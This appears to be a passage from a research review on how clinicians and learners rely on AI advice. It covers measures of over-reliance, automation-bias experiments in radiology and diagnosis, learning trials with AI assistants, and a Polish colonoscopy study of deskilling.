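A negative habituation effect means that long-standing users make worse decisions with AI than newcomers, but it doesn't explain why. They may have come to trust the AI too much, or grown tired of false alarms and started to ignore its advice. Wang and Baiocchi suggest interviewing these users to find out. Researchers can also count how often people accept incorrect advice (over-reliance) and how often they reject correct advice (under-reliance).

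Many experiments report other measures. Of the 22 studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 13 measured over-reliance and eight measured under-reliance. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often people changed their answer after seeing its advice. Most also used questionnaires, for example about trust, but people can trust a system highly without being able to tell when it is wrong.

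As the first section showed, agreement rates alone can't reveal over-reliance, and neither can rates of overriding or switching. In an invented example, two radiologists each judge 100 images, first alone and then with the AI's answer. Each is right on 80 images at first, and the AI is right on 90. Each radiologist's first answers differ from the AI's on 22 images. The AI is right on 16 of these and the radiologist on six. On four other images, both the radiologist and the AI are wrong.

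| | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer agrees with the AI | 89 of 100 | 89 of 100 |
| Overrides the AI | 11 of 100 | 11 of 100 |
| Switches to the AI's answer after disagreeing | 11 of 22 | 11 of 22 |
| Accepts wrong advice | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Rejects right advice | 6 of 90 | 8 of 90 |
| Switches from a wrong answer to right advice | 10 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Keeps a right answer despite wrong advice | 5 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
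| Correct final answers | 89 | 85 |

Readers A and B agree with the AI, override it and change their answers at the same rates. But A gets four more images right, because A mostly switches when the AI is right, while B is about as likely to switch when it is wrong. On 78 of the 89 images, each reader had already reached the AI's answer on their own, so most of the agreement isn't reliance. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) therefore measures appropriate reliance only where people first disagree with the AI.

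In 2023, Schemmer and colleagues introduced two measures that do this, and *Explain To Decide* (2023) shows how to calculate them. "Relative AI reliance" is the share of wrong first answers that people correct when the AI's advice is right. It is 63% for A and 50% for B. "Relative self-reliance" is the share of right first answers that people keep when the AI's advice is wrong. It is 83% for A and 50% for B.

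Relative self-reliance comes close to the strict definition of over-reliance, which counts only errors that the expert could have avoided. Reader A accepted five wrong answers from the AI but had made the same mistake alone on four of those images, so A gave up a right answer only on the fifth. A right first answer may have been a guess, so it is imperfect evidence that the reader knew the answer.

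*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists some studies that report these two measures separately, others that add them and others that take their ratio. A ratio can be badly misleading because it would be 1 both for Reader B, who scores 50% on both measures, and for a perfect reader, who scores 100% on both.

Separate figures for wrong advice can also change how an experiment is interpreted. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, adding explanations to the AI's advice raised the overall measure of appropriate reliance by two to four percentage points. But people overrode wrong advice in 37.7% of cases with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that chance could explain. The overall gain is therefore not evidence that explanations helped people recognise wrong advice.

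### Too much reliance or the wrong cases

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines over-reliance differently, by comparing the share of disagreements in which a person sides with the AI to the share that would give the best results. In the example, a radiologist who always knew which side was right would follow the AI in 16 of 22 disagreements, or 73%. Both readers followed it in only half, so by this definition both under-relied on it, even though Reader B accepted seven of its ten wrong answers.

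Guo and colleagues adopted this definition because the usual one had led to contradictions. In several experiments where teams did worse than the AI alone, researchers attributed most of the loss to people accepting wrong advice, even though such a loss seems to mean that people should have followed the AI more.

They resolve this by splitting the loss into two parts. A radiologist who settled every disagreement with the AI correctly would get 96 images right. One who followed the AI in only 11 disagreements, but chose those 11 as well as possible, would get 91 right. Each reader therefore gets five more images wrong by following the AI too rarely. Following it in the wrong disagreements adds another two errors for A and another six for B. Telling the readers how accurate the AI is might reduce the first loss, but it won't help them recognise which of its answers are wrong.

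The figure of 96 holds only if the images contain enough information to settle every disagreement. Guo and colleagues' benchmark depends on the information available to the person, so with real images it would probably be below 96.

All measures based on switching require the expert to answer before seeing the AI's advice. Of the 22 studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 20 collected this initial answer. In routine work, radiologists may see the software's marks immediately, and having to commit to an answer first may make them more careful. Experiments could therefore show less over-reliance than occurs in routine work.

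The same review found that 20 of the 22 studies used novices, and that few followed reliance over time. Studies of novices can show how people react to advice on an unfamiliar task, but they can't measure deskilling because the participants never had the skill.

### Advice on a scale

When the answer is a number, such as a patient's risk of cancer, people can move part of the way towards the advice. Researchers then use the weight of advice:

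weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

A doctor who first estimates a risk of 20%, sees a computed risk of 40% and settles on 30% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means the doctor ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely. The first answer matters here too because, as *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) explains, a final answer close to the advice may come from someone who was already close to it and didn't change their mind.

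The same average weight on advice can result from very different behaviour. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* (Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou, 2022) found that general practitioners, on average, gave equal weight to their own judgement and an algorithm's. They may have usually moved halfway towards the algorithm's answer, or they may have ignored it half the time and adopted it the other half. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* credits Soll and Larrick with this warning. In *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death in advanced cancer*, clinicians gave an algorithm's advice an average weight of 0.44 and another clinician's 0.31. The standard deviations were 0.36 and 0.33, so the weights varied widely around both averages.

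The measure is unreliable when the advice is close to the first answer. If a doctor says 20%, the algorithm says 21% and the doctor settles on 23%, the weight is 3. To limit this problem, one analysis in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) cuts off weights below 0 or above 1 and leaves out advice less than five units from the first answer, which also removes cases where people nearly agreed with the advice from the start. Even a reliable weight shows only how far people moved toward the advice, and a high weight is a good sign only if the advice was better than their first answer.

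### Lost skill, more caution or less effort

Suppose radiologists who have lost access to AI now find 70% of cancers instead of 80%. They may have become worse at recognising cancer, or more reluctant to report a suspicious area. Signal detection theory separates these explanations, and *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) applies it to decisions made with the help of a machine.

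The theory assumes that each image gives the radiologist an impression of how suspicious it is. Images with cancer look more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap. The radiologist reports every image above some threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average impressions of the two groups, measured in standard deviations. In this theory the word refers to the ability to tell the groups apart, not to the share of cancers found. Researchers calculate d′ from the hit rate *H*, the share of cancers reported, and the false alarm rate *F*, the share of healthy images reported:

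d′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

The function *z* converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve. For example, *z*(0.80) is 0.84 and *z*(0.10) is −1.28. The threshold is *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)], and a higher value means more caution.

| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | Threshold *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| After, if more cautious | 70% | 5% | 2.17 | 0.56 |
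| After, if less able to recognise cancer | 70% | 17% | 1.48 | 0.21 |

The radiologists find ten percentage points fewer cancers in both of the later situations. If they have become more cautious about reporting cancer, they can still tell the images apart as well as before. With only a count of what doctors find, researchers cannot tell this caution from a loss of skill, and the detection rates in the colonoscopy studies have this weakness.

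More caution in reporting images can still harm patients. At MASAI's rate of about eight cancers per 1,000 women, the cautious radiologists would miss almost one more cancer per 1,000 women and raise about 50 fewer false alarms. Whether that is worse overall depends on how one weighs a missed cancer against an unnecessary recall. These radiologists need advice on when to report an image rather than lessons in recognising cancer.

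Estimates of d′ need many cases. With 100 cancers and 100 healthy images in each period, a standard test would detect the fall from 2.12 to 1.48 only a little more than half the time. If a radiologist raises no false alarms, the formula gives an infinite value. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses a common correction, which adds half a case to the count and one to the total. The formula also assumes that impressions vary as much among healthy images as among diseased ones. If they don't, d′ can change when only the threshold has moved. Researchers can check this assumption by asking radiologists how confident they are about each image.

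*Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies the same method to advice, counting a switch to right advice as a hit and a switch to wrong advice as a false alarm. By this measure, Reader A from the earlier example has a d′ of 1.29 and Reader B has a d′ of 0. A radiologist who starts to accept more wrong advice may be accepting all advice more readily, as automation bias would suggest, or may have become worse at recognising bad advice, which could be a sign of deskilling.

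Signal detection theory does not separate lost skill from reduced effort. A radiologist who only glances at each image will mix up healthy and diseased ones more often, and d′ will fall even if they could still read the images well. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), for example, found that participants solved fewer problems after losing access to AI, but also skipped more. To judge effort, researchers need to record how long people spend on each case and how many they skip. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* notes that the Polish colonoscopy study did not report withdrawal times, which would show how long doctors spent looking.

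Less time doesn't prove less effort, because skilled people also work fast. A better test is to randomly offer some of the radiologists a reward for accuracy or require a minimum reading time. The three explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | d′ | Threshold | Time and skipped cases | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost skill | Falls | May stay the same | May stay the same | Renewed practice |
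| More caution | Stays about the same | Rises | May stay the same | Guidance on when to report |
| Less effort | Falls | May change | Less time or more skipped cases | A reward or a minimum reading time |

More than one explanation may apply, and reduced effort can turn into lost skill over time. Testing can also hide reduced effort, because radiologists who know that someone is checking their answers may try harder than usual. A hospital would therefore need both a formal test of what its radiologists can do without AI and records of what they do during ordinary outages. For both, it needs confirmed diagnoses for images with and without cancer, reading times, and the same measurements from before the AI was introduced. It also needs a comparison group without AI to rule out other causes, such as a change in staffing or workload.

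## Controlled experiments on reliance and learning

Most experiments on people who work with AI last a single session. Some give experts wrong advice and record how often it misleads them. Others let people learn or practise a task with AI and then test them without it.

### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale on which higher categories mean a stronger suspicion of cancer. The radiologists saw suggestions that the researchers presented as coming from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, as Sánchez (2026) describes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

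AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* gives the share of mammograms that each group rated correctly. The last two columns of the table, calculated from those shares, show each group's overall accuracy if the AI is wrong in 30% of cases, as in the test, or in 5%.

| Radiologists | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Overall, AI wrong in 30% | Overall, AI wrong in 5% |
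|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% | 77% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% | 78% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% | 80% |

All three groups were less accurate when the advice was wrong than when it was right, and the difference was statistically significant in each group. The groups did about equally well with right advice, but with wrong advice the very experienced radiologists rated more than twice as many mammograms correctly as the inexperienced ones. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, which would mean unnecessary tests for healthy women.

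The radiologists had suggestions for every image, so the fall from 79.7% to 19.8% combines the benefit of right advice with the harm of wrong advice. If an inexperienced radiologist would have rated 60% of the images correctly alone, right advice added about 20 percentage points and wrong advice took away about 40, but with a baseline of 40% those figures would be reversed. Each of the four effects in Wang and Baiocchi's scheme compares people with different access to AI or different experience of it, so the experiment estimates none of them.

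A wrong rating also doesn't prove that the radiologist followed the AI, since BI-RADS has several categories and the radiologist may have chosen a different wrong one from the AI's. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with residents (doctors in specialist training), addresses this by counting an answer as automation bias only when it matches the AI's wrong suggestion. This rule still counts residents who would have made the same mistake without the AI.

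*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a smaller study, did include readings without AI. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, on 20 brain scans, reading each scan once with AI and once without. On half of the scans, the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. The table shows how often the readers correctly rated these scans as unremarkable.

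| Readers | Without AI | With the AI's false finding |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

This comparison roughly measures the AI's immediate effect on readers, but only in cases where the AI is wrong. The inexperienced readers did as well as the others without the AI, so the false findings clearly misled them. The result for very experienced readers is less certain because it comes from only three people, whose thirty readings are too few to rule out an effect of ten percentage points or more.

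Both studies suggest that experience gives people some protection against wrong advice, although in the mammography experiment even very experienced radiologists got more than half of the images with wrong advice wrong. This fits the earlier suggestion that deskilling can lead to over-reliance, but neither study tests that, because both compare different people at one time instead of following the same people as their skill changes.

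### Doctors given faulty advice from language models

Between June and August 2025, Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the preprint of the trial, reports that the physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). One group had access to recommendations without errors. For the other group, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

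Under the *Trust or Verify?* protocol, graders did not know whether a physician had received error-free or faulty recommendations. They scored the possible diagnoses each physician listed, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps. The average score was 84.9% with error-free recommendations and 73.3% with faulty ones, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians in the error-free group put the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% in the other group, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6).

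These averages include the three cases in which both groups received the same advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the errors lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points. The averages also include physicians who never looked at the recommendations. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the faulty advice was probably larger.

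The trial shows that doctors trained in AI can still be misled. It is often described as showing that such training does not protect them, but it had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the harm. A later trial with 72 physicians, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, kept the three faulty recommendations for everyone and tested whether warnings helped. The warnings raised scores by 7.6 points (1.4 to 13.9).

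Every physician in the first trial had access to AI advice, so the trial compares sound recommendations with faulty ones and can't show whether doctors would do better without AI. An earlier randomised trial reviewed by Sánchez made that comparison using GPT-4 without planted errors. Physicians with access to the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that chance could easily explain, while the model alone scored 92%. The more obvious problem in that trial was that doctors gained almost nothing from a model that outperformed them.

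Written cases also leave out much of a consultation. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors received spoken advice while they were still questioning a simulated patient, and the paper also reports a sign of over-reliance. A doctor who gets advice during a consultation can check a doubtful suggestion by asking the patient another question, but has less time to think about it.

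### How a high error rate changes behaviour

Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the AI's suggestions wrong after the first ten, and Qazi and colleagues altered half of theirs. Such high rates keep the number of cases manageable. If the AI were wrong in 1% of cases, each radiologist would have to read about 1,200 mammograms to see 12 wrong suggestions.

The high error rate exaggerates the overall damage. In the mammography table, wrong advice lowers the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists by 18 points when the AI errs in 30% of cases, but only by three points when it errs in 5%. The calculation assumes the radiologists respond to each piece of advice the same way at both rates, which is doubtful.

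People who notice many errors may become more suspicious. Wang and Baiocchi cite studies in which early mistakes by an algorithm made people rely on it too little. Participants in a test with many errors may therefore reject more of both the wrong and the right advice than they would in routine work. If the AI is wrong in 30% of cases, a radiologist sees an error about every three images, but at 2% they see one about every 50. Bainbridge's argument about monitoring also applies, because someone who almost never finds an error has little reason to keep looking.

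A wrong-advice experiment can therefore overstate the total number of mistakes and understate how readily people accept each error. In the test, very experienced radiologists misrated about 55% of the images with wrong advice, or about 16 images in every 100 when 30 of the 100 suggestions are wrong. If rarer errors made them less careful and they misrated 75% of the images with wrong advice, an AI that was wrong in 5% of cases would lead to only about four mistakes per 100 images.

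The order of the errors also matters. In the mammography experiment, the AI's first ten suggestions were correct. A standard estimate for someone with no prior opinion is (successes + 1) / (trials + 2), so a radiologist who recognised all ten as correct would put the AI's accuracy at 11/12, or 92%. The AI was then right only 70% of the time, but someone who kept trusting it was acting reasonably on what they had seen. The experiment resembles a small-scale distribution shift, in which users come to trust a model before it gets worse, although ten images are a poor substitute for three years of use.

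Participants can only adjust to errors they recognise. An experienced radiologist may notice that several suggestions are wrong and check the rest more carefully, while a beginner who misses those errors keeps trusting the AI. A high error rate could therefore widen the gap between them, and part of the experienced radiologists' advantage in the table might disappear if errors were rare. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning radiologists to different error rates and comparing how they handle the same wrong suggestions.

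Test sets also often contain a much higher proportion of cancers than screening does. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, studied how this affects radiologists using mammograms, half of which showed cancer. In MASAI, fewer than one woman in 100 had cancer. A radiologist who learns that cancer is common in the test may mark more images as suspicious than usual, with or without AI, so the numbers of cancers found and false alarms do not carry over directly to screening.

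A hospital can conclude from these experiments that its doctors are vulnerable to wrong advice, but it can't tell whether their over-reliance will grow with use, because none of the experiments compares long-standing users with newcomers.

### Learning to program with an AI assistant

In experiments on learning, by contrast, researchers take the AI away before measuring performance. Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran one at the AI company Anthropic, reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They gave 52 programmers two tasks using Trio, a Python programming library that none of them had used before. All participants received written instructions and could search the web. Half also had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution. Participants had up to 35 minutes for the tasks and then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

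Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, reports that programmers who had used the assistant scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for those who had not, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations (P = 0.010). A rough calculation from these figures gives a 95% interval of about 4 to 30 percentage points, so the true effect could be small or very large. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. However, everyone in the AI group finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

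The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI made more errors during the tasks and had to fix them. If they are right, people who used AI got less practice in the skill that programmers need to check an assistant's work.

In Wang and Baiocchi's terms, the trial estimates a skilling effect after less than an hour of exposure. The negative result is short-term never-skilling rather than deskilling, because no participant knew Trio at the start.

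More than half of the participants had been programming for at least seven years, although Anthropic describes them as "mostly junior". They were new to the library, and people without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience. The result is therefore more relevant to established professionals than "mostly junior" implies.

The instructions may have made the effect larger or smaller. The researchers told participants that a quiz would follow, which gave them a reason to learn, but also asked them to finish as fast as they could and paid a flat fee. An engineer might ask for more explanations with more time, or for none with a deadline and no quiz.

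Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of how people used the assistant and sorted 24 of the 26 into six groups.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
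| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

The 12 people in the first three groups averaged 33%, and the 12 in the other three averaged 69%, about the same as people without AI. This doesn't show that asking for explanations prevents the loss, because participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked about concepts may have been more interested or more able to begin with. The groups are also tiny, and the patterns were classified as low-scoring or high-scoring after the results were known, which guarantees a gap between them.

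Shen and Tamkin struggled to get participants to work without AI, as METR did when it tried to repeat its own trial. In their first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25% did so despite explicit warnings. Shen and Tamkin then moved to another recruitment platform, where they could check screen recordings.

### Ten minutes of help with fractions and reading

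*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu and colleagues) reports three larger trials with 1,222 people in the United States, recruited through an online platform. Participants worked on fraction problems in the first two trials and answered reading questions from practice material for a US college entrance exam in the third. Half or slightly more of them had an assistant based on GPT-5. For the fraction problems, the assistant already had the solutions. After about ten minutes, the researchers removed the assistant without warning and gave both groups the same three problems.

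The table shows performance on those three problems. The effect size is the difference in problems solved, in standard deviations, with its 95% confidence interval.

| Trial | People analysed | Solved, AI group | Solved, control group | Effect size | Skipped, AI and control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | −0.45 (−0.69 to −0.22) | 20% and 11% |
| 2, fractions | 585 | 71% | 77% | −0.20 (−0.36 to −0.03) | 10% and 7% |
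| 3, reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | −0.42 (−0.73 to −0.11) | 8% and 1% |

The first result is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but participants with AI could pass this test by copying its answers. They excluded 43 of 163 people from the control group and only six of 191 from the AI group, which left more weak participants in the AI group. In the second trial, they based exclusions on a test taken before the AI was available. The effect fell by more than half, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

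*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of learning experiments, gives a single effect of about −0.42 for all three trials. That figure matches only the reading trial. The second trial is the largest and corrects the main flaw of the first, so its estimate of −0.20 is a better guide to the effect on fractions.

These trials also estimate a skilling effect, but it may reflect reduced effort more than skill. Pay did not depend on correct answers, and participants could skip problems without penalty. Skipping doesn't explain the whole difference, because the AI group also solved a smaller share of the problems it attempted. Its shares in the first, second and third trials were 71%, 79% and 83%, compared with 83%, 83% and 90% for the control group. The remaining gap could come from careless attempts or from missed practice, since the control group had worked through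 all the earlier problems themselves.

Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people might give up sooner. Working alone may feel slower and harder after an assistant has solved problems in seconds, and people who let it do the work never find out what they can manage alone. The trials don't test either explanation. They also can't show how long the effect lasts, because participants did the final problems immediately after losing access to the AI.

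As in the programming trial, how people used the AI was related to how well they did later. In the second trial, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about as many as the control group.

People in the AI group who said they had not used the assistant did best, solving 89% of the problems. They scored 12 points higher than the control group, which also worked without help. The assistant can't have caused that difference, so it probably reflects who chose not to use it. The groups had scored similarly on easy problems at the start, but those problems evidently missed some relevant differences between them. The same selection effect could explain why people who asked for hints did better than those who asked for answers.

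### When AI improves later unaided work

Using AI to study can also help people do better without it. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), Contractor and Reyes randomly allowed some students to use an AI assistant in a learning session and then tested everyone without it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* reports 211 participants and a gain from AI of 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 61st. Students without AI improved by 1.02 standard deviations during the session, so AI increased learning by about a quarter. Part of the gain from AI remained a week later.

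Some of the gain may be due to cheating, because students given AI were more likely to break the rules on the first test. Excluding students whom the proctors caught gives an estimate of 0.24 standard deviations, and excluding those who admitted breaking the rules gives 0.15. These estimates are uncertain too, because excluding rule-breakers can make the two groups less comparable. But they all point towards a benefit, the opposite of the results of Shen and Tamkin and of Liu and colleagues.

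The difference in purpose may explain much of the disagreement. Contractor and Reyes's students used the AI to study. Shen and Tamkin's programmers had to finish a task quickly, and Liu and colleagues' participants could simply ask for an answer. A radiologist with a full list of patients is closer to the programmers' position, even if the software could also explain its findings.

AI can also improve people's work without affecting what they learn. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes a 2025 experiment by Fan and colleagues in which ChatGPT helped 117 participants write better essays, with no detectable difference in how much they learned. Kevin Crowston, an information scientist at Syracuse University, told Lenharo that people in this position are "borrowing skills from the AI". Their performance falls back when they lose the AI, but that isn't evidence that their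 own skills have declined.

Contractor and Reyes also found larger gains among students who asked the AI for explanations than among those who had it generate text, but these students again chose how to use it. Researchers have to assign the type of use to find out whether it causes the difference. Bastani and colleagues did this in 2025 with secondary school students practising mathematics. Liu and colleagues report that practice with ordinary GPT-4 lowered students' later unaided performance, and that a version designed as a tutor, with built-in support for learning, reduced part of this harm. This is better evidence for changing how an assistant responds, but reducing a loss is a weaker result than the gain Contractor and Reyes found.

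Another approach is to raise the cost of using the AI. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* reports an experiment with logic puzzles in which participants could request AI help at a low cost, at a high cost, or not at all. The low-cost group asked for help more often than the high-cost group. Its average reward later rose by 1.32 from its level before the AI, compared with 1.66 for the high-cost group and 1.95 for the group without AI. This order is consistent with more help leading to less learning, but the evidence is weak. Even the difference between the low-cost group and the group without AI reached only P < 0.10 in a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction.

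### From short experiments to established skills

A radiologist with 20 years' experience will not forget how to read mammograms in ten minutes. The adults in Liu and colleagues' trials had presumably learned fractions at school, so these trials come closer to testing an existing skill than the Trio experiment does. But the control group practised during the session, so the AI group may have missed the benefit of a warm-up rather than lost any skill.

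Reduced effort could affect experts much sooner than deskilling would. If working alone feels harder after a morning with AI, a radiologist who has lost no skill might still look less carefully during an outage that afternoon. Professional duty and the risk to patients may prevent this. Liu and colleagues' participants had no patients and lost nothing by skipping a problem, so the size of the effect in that study is a poor guide to its size in radiologists.

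The findings on missed learning apply more directly to trainees, who still have to acquire the skill. A resident who sees the software's marks before examining an image could miss the same kind of practice as a programmer who asks for code before trying to write it. The comparison is uncertain, however, because residents read images for years and senior colleagues correct them. Early losses might shrink as residents catch up, or grow if they keep relying on the software to search the images.

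Experienced professionals also have to learn new things. Most of Shen and Tamkin's participants had programmed for years, yet those who used AI learned less about Trio. By analogy, a radiologist might keep the ability to read familiar mammograms but learn less about a new type of scan if AI is there from the first day. Testing the radiologist on familiar mammograms without AI would show no loss, because they learned to read those before the AI arrived.

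## Colonoscopy studies before, during and after AI use

Several colonoscopy studies have followed experienced doctors through months of routine work with AI, which none of the experiments in the previous section did. Their results differ on whether doctors' unaided performance falls.

### The task and how hospitals measure it

In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist passes a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the large bowel and inspects the lining while slowly withdrawing the tube. The aim is to find and remove polyps (growths on the lining), especially adenomas, which can turn into cancer. Computer-aided detection (CADe) analyses the live video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp, and the endoscopist decides whether it is one. CADe can't mark a polyp that never appears on camera, so detection still depends on how thoroughly the endoscopist looks behind the folds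 of the bowel.

The usual measure of colonoscopy quality is the adenoma detection rate (ADR), the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. It matters because patients whose endoscopists have a higher ADR are less likely to die of bowel cancer afterwards (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026, *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*). Hospitals can calculate the ADR without knowing which adenomas their endoscopists missed.

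The ADR also depends on the patients. In the Polish study described below, endoscopists found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over but 14.8% of younger ones. A falling ADR can therefore mean that endoscopists are missing more adenomas or that their patients have fewer. Like other detection rates, it also can't distinguish lost skill from caution or reduced effort.

Randomised trials generally find that computer-aided detection (CADe) raises the adenoma detection rate (ADR). Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a pooled analysis of 44 trials in which the ADR was 44.7% with CADe and 36.7% without. It is less clear whether finding these extra adenomas prevents cancer. In 2025, the American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation for or against CADe because the evidence on cancer and deaths was too uncertain.

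### The Polish study

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) used records from four Polish centres taking part in a randomised trial of CADe. The centres introduced the software between 25 November and 14 December 2021. From then on, it switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so endoscopists alternated between working with and without it.

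Budzyń and colleagues compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months or so before the centres introduced AI with unaided colonoscopies from the three months or so after. They left out each centre's first 100 procedures after the introduction to give endoscopists time to get used to the software. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average.

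The endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the introduction of AI and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of those 648 patients. After adjustment for age, sex and alarm symptoms such as bleeding, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

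The size of the fall varied greatly between centres:

| Centre | Unaided ADR before | Unaided ADR after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |

Rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. This could explain why rates fell more at some centres than at others, but it would explain the overall drop only if the overall rate that autumn had been unusually high.

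The result also depends heavily on the five women among the 19 endoscopists, who account for about two-thirds of the missing detections. Their ADR fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The men's ADR fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could be due to chance. With groups this small, the difference may have more to do with these individuals or their centres than with their sex, and it is hard to predict what would happen to other endoscopists.

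### Other explanations for the fall

Differences between the two groups of patients don't easily explain the result. The later patients were slightly younger (median age 59 instead of 62), which should lower the ADR, and more of them were men, which should raise it. For age alone to lower the ADR by six points, the share of patients aged 60 or over would have had to drop by about 29 points. The odds ratio was 0.70 before adjustment and barely changed after it.

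However, adjustment can only account for differences that the centres recorded. The reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 35.1% of the earlier patients and 39.8% of the later ones. Zhou considers the remaining differences between the groups a major concern.

One likely source of such differences is the suspension of Poland's colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022. The study covered only diagnostic colonoscopies, and the suspension let the centres take more of these patients from their waiting lists. The number of procedures in the analysis rose from 795 to 1,382. The second figure includes procedures done with AI but excludes the first 100 at each centre.

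Budzyń and colleagues describe this as an almost two-fold increase and a possible confounder. The extra procedures replaced screening colonoscopies that the study had never counted, so the endoscopists' workload did not necessarily double. The change in patients may matter more than the workload. If the patients from the waiting lists had fewer adenomas, the ADR would have fallen without any change in skill, just as a fall in prevalence can make an unchanged model look worse.

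The earlier colonoscopies also took place mostly in autumn and the later ones in winter. Without similar centres that had no AI to compare with, researchers can't separate the effect of AI from that of anything else that changed that winter.

The ADR in colonoscopies with AI was 25.3% (186 of 734), lower than the 28.4% the same endoscopists had achieved without AI a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues cite a trial in which this software raised the ADR by about 20% in relative terms. If the patients had been similar and the endoscopists equally skilled, an increase of that size would have raised the ADR from 28.4% to about 34%.

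The low figure suggests that something reduced detection both with and without AI, such as a change in the patients. Deskilling could also reduce both, because endoscopists still have to bring polyps into view when AI is on. But the difference between 28.4% and 25.3% is small enough to be due to chance, and CADe often improves detection less in routine practice than in trials.

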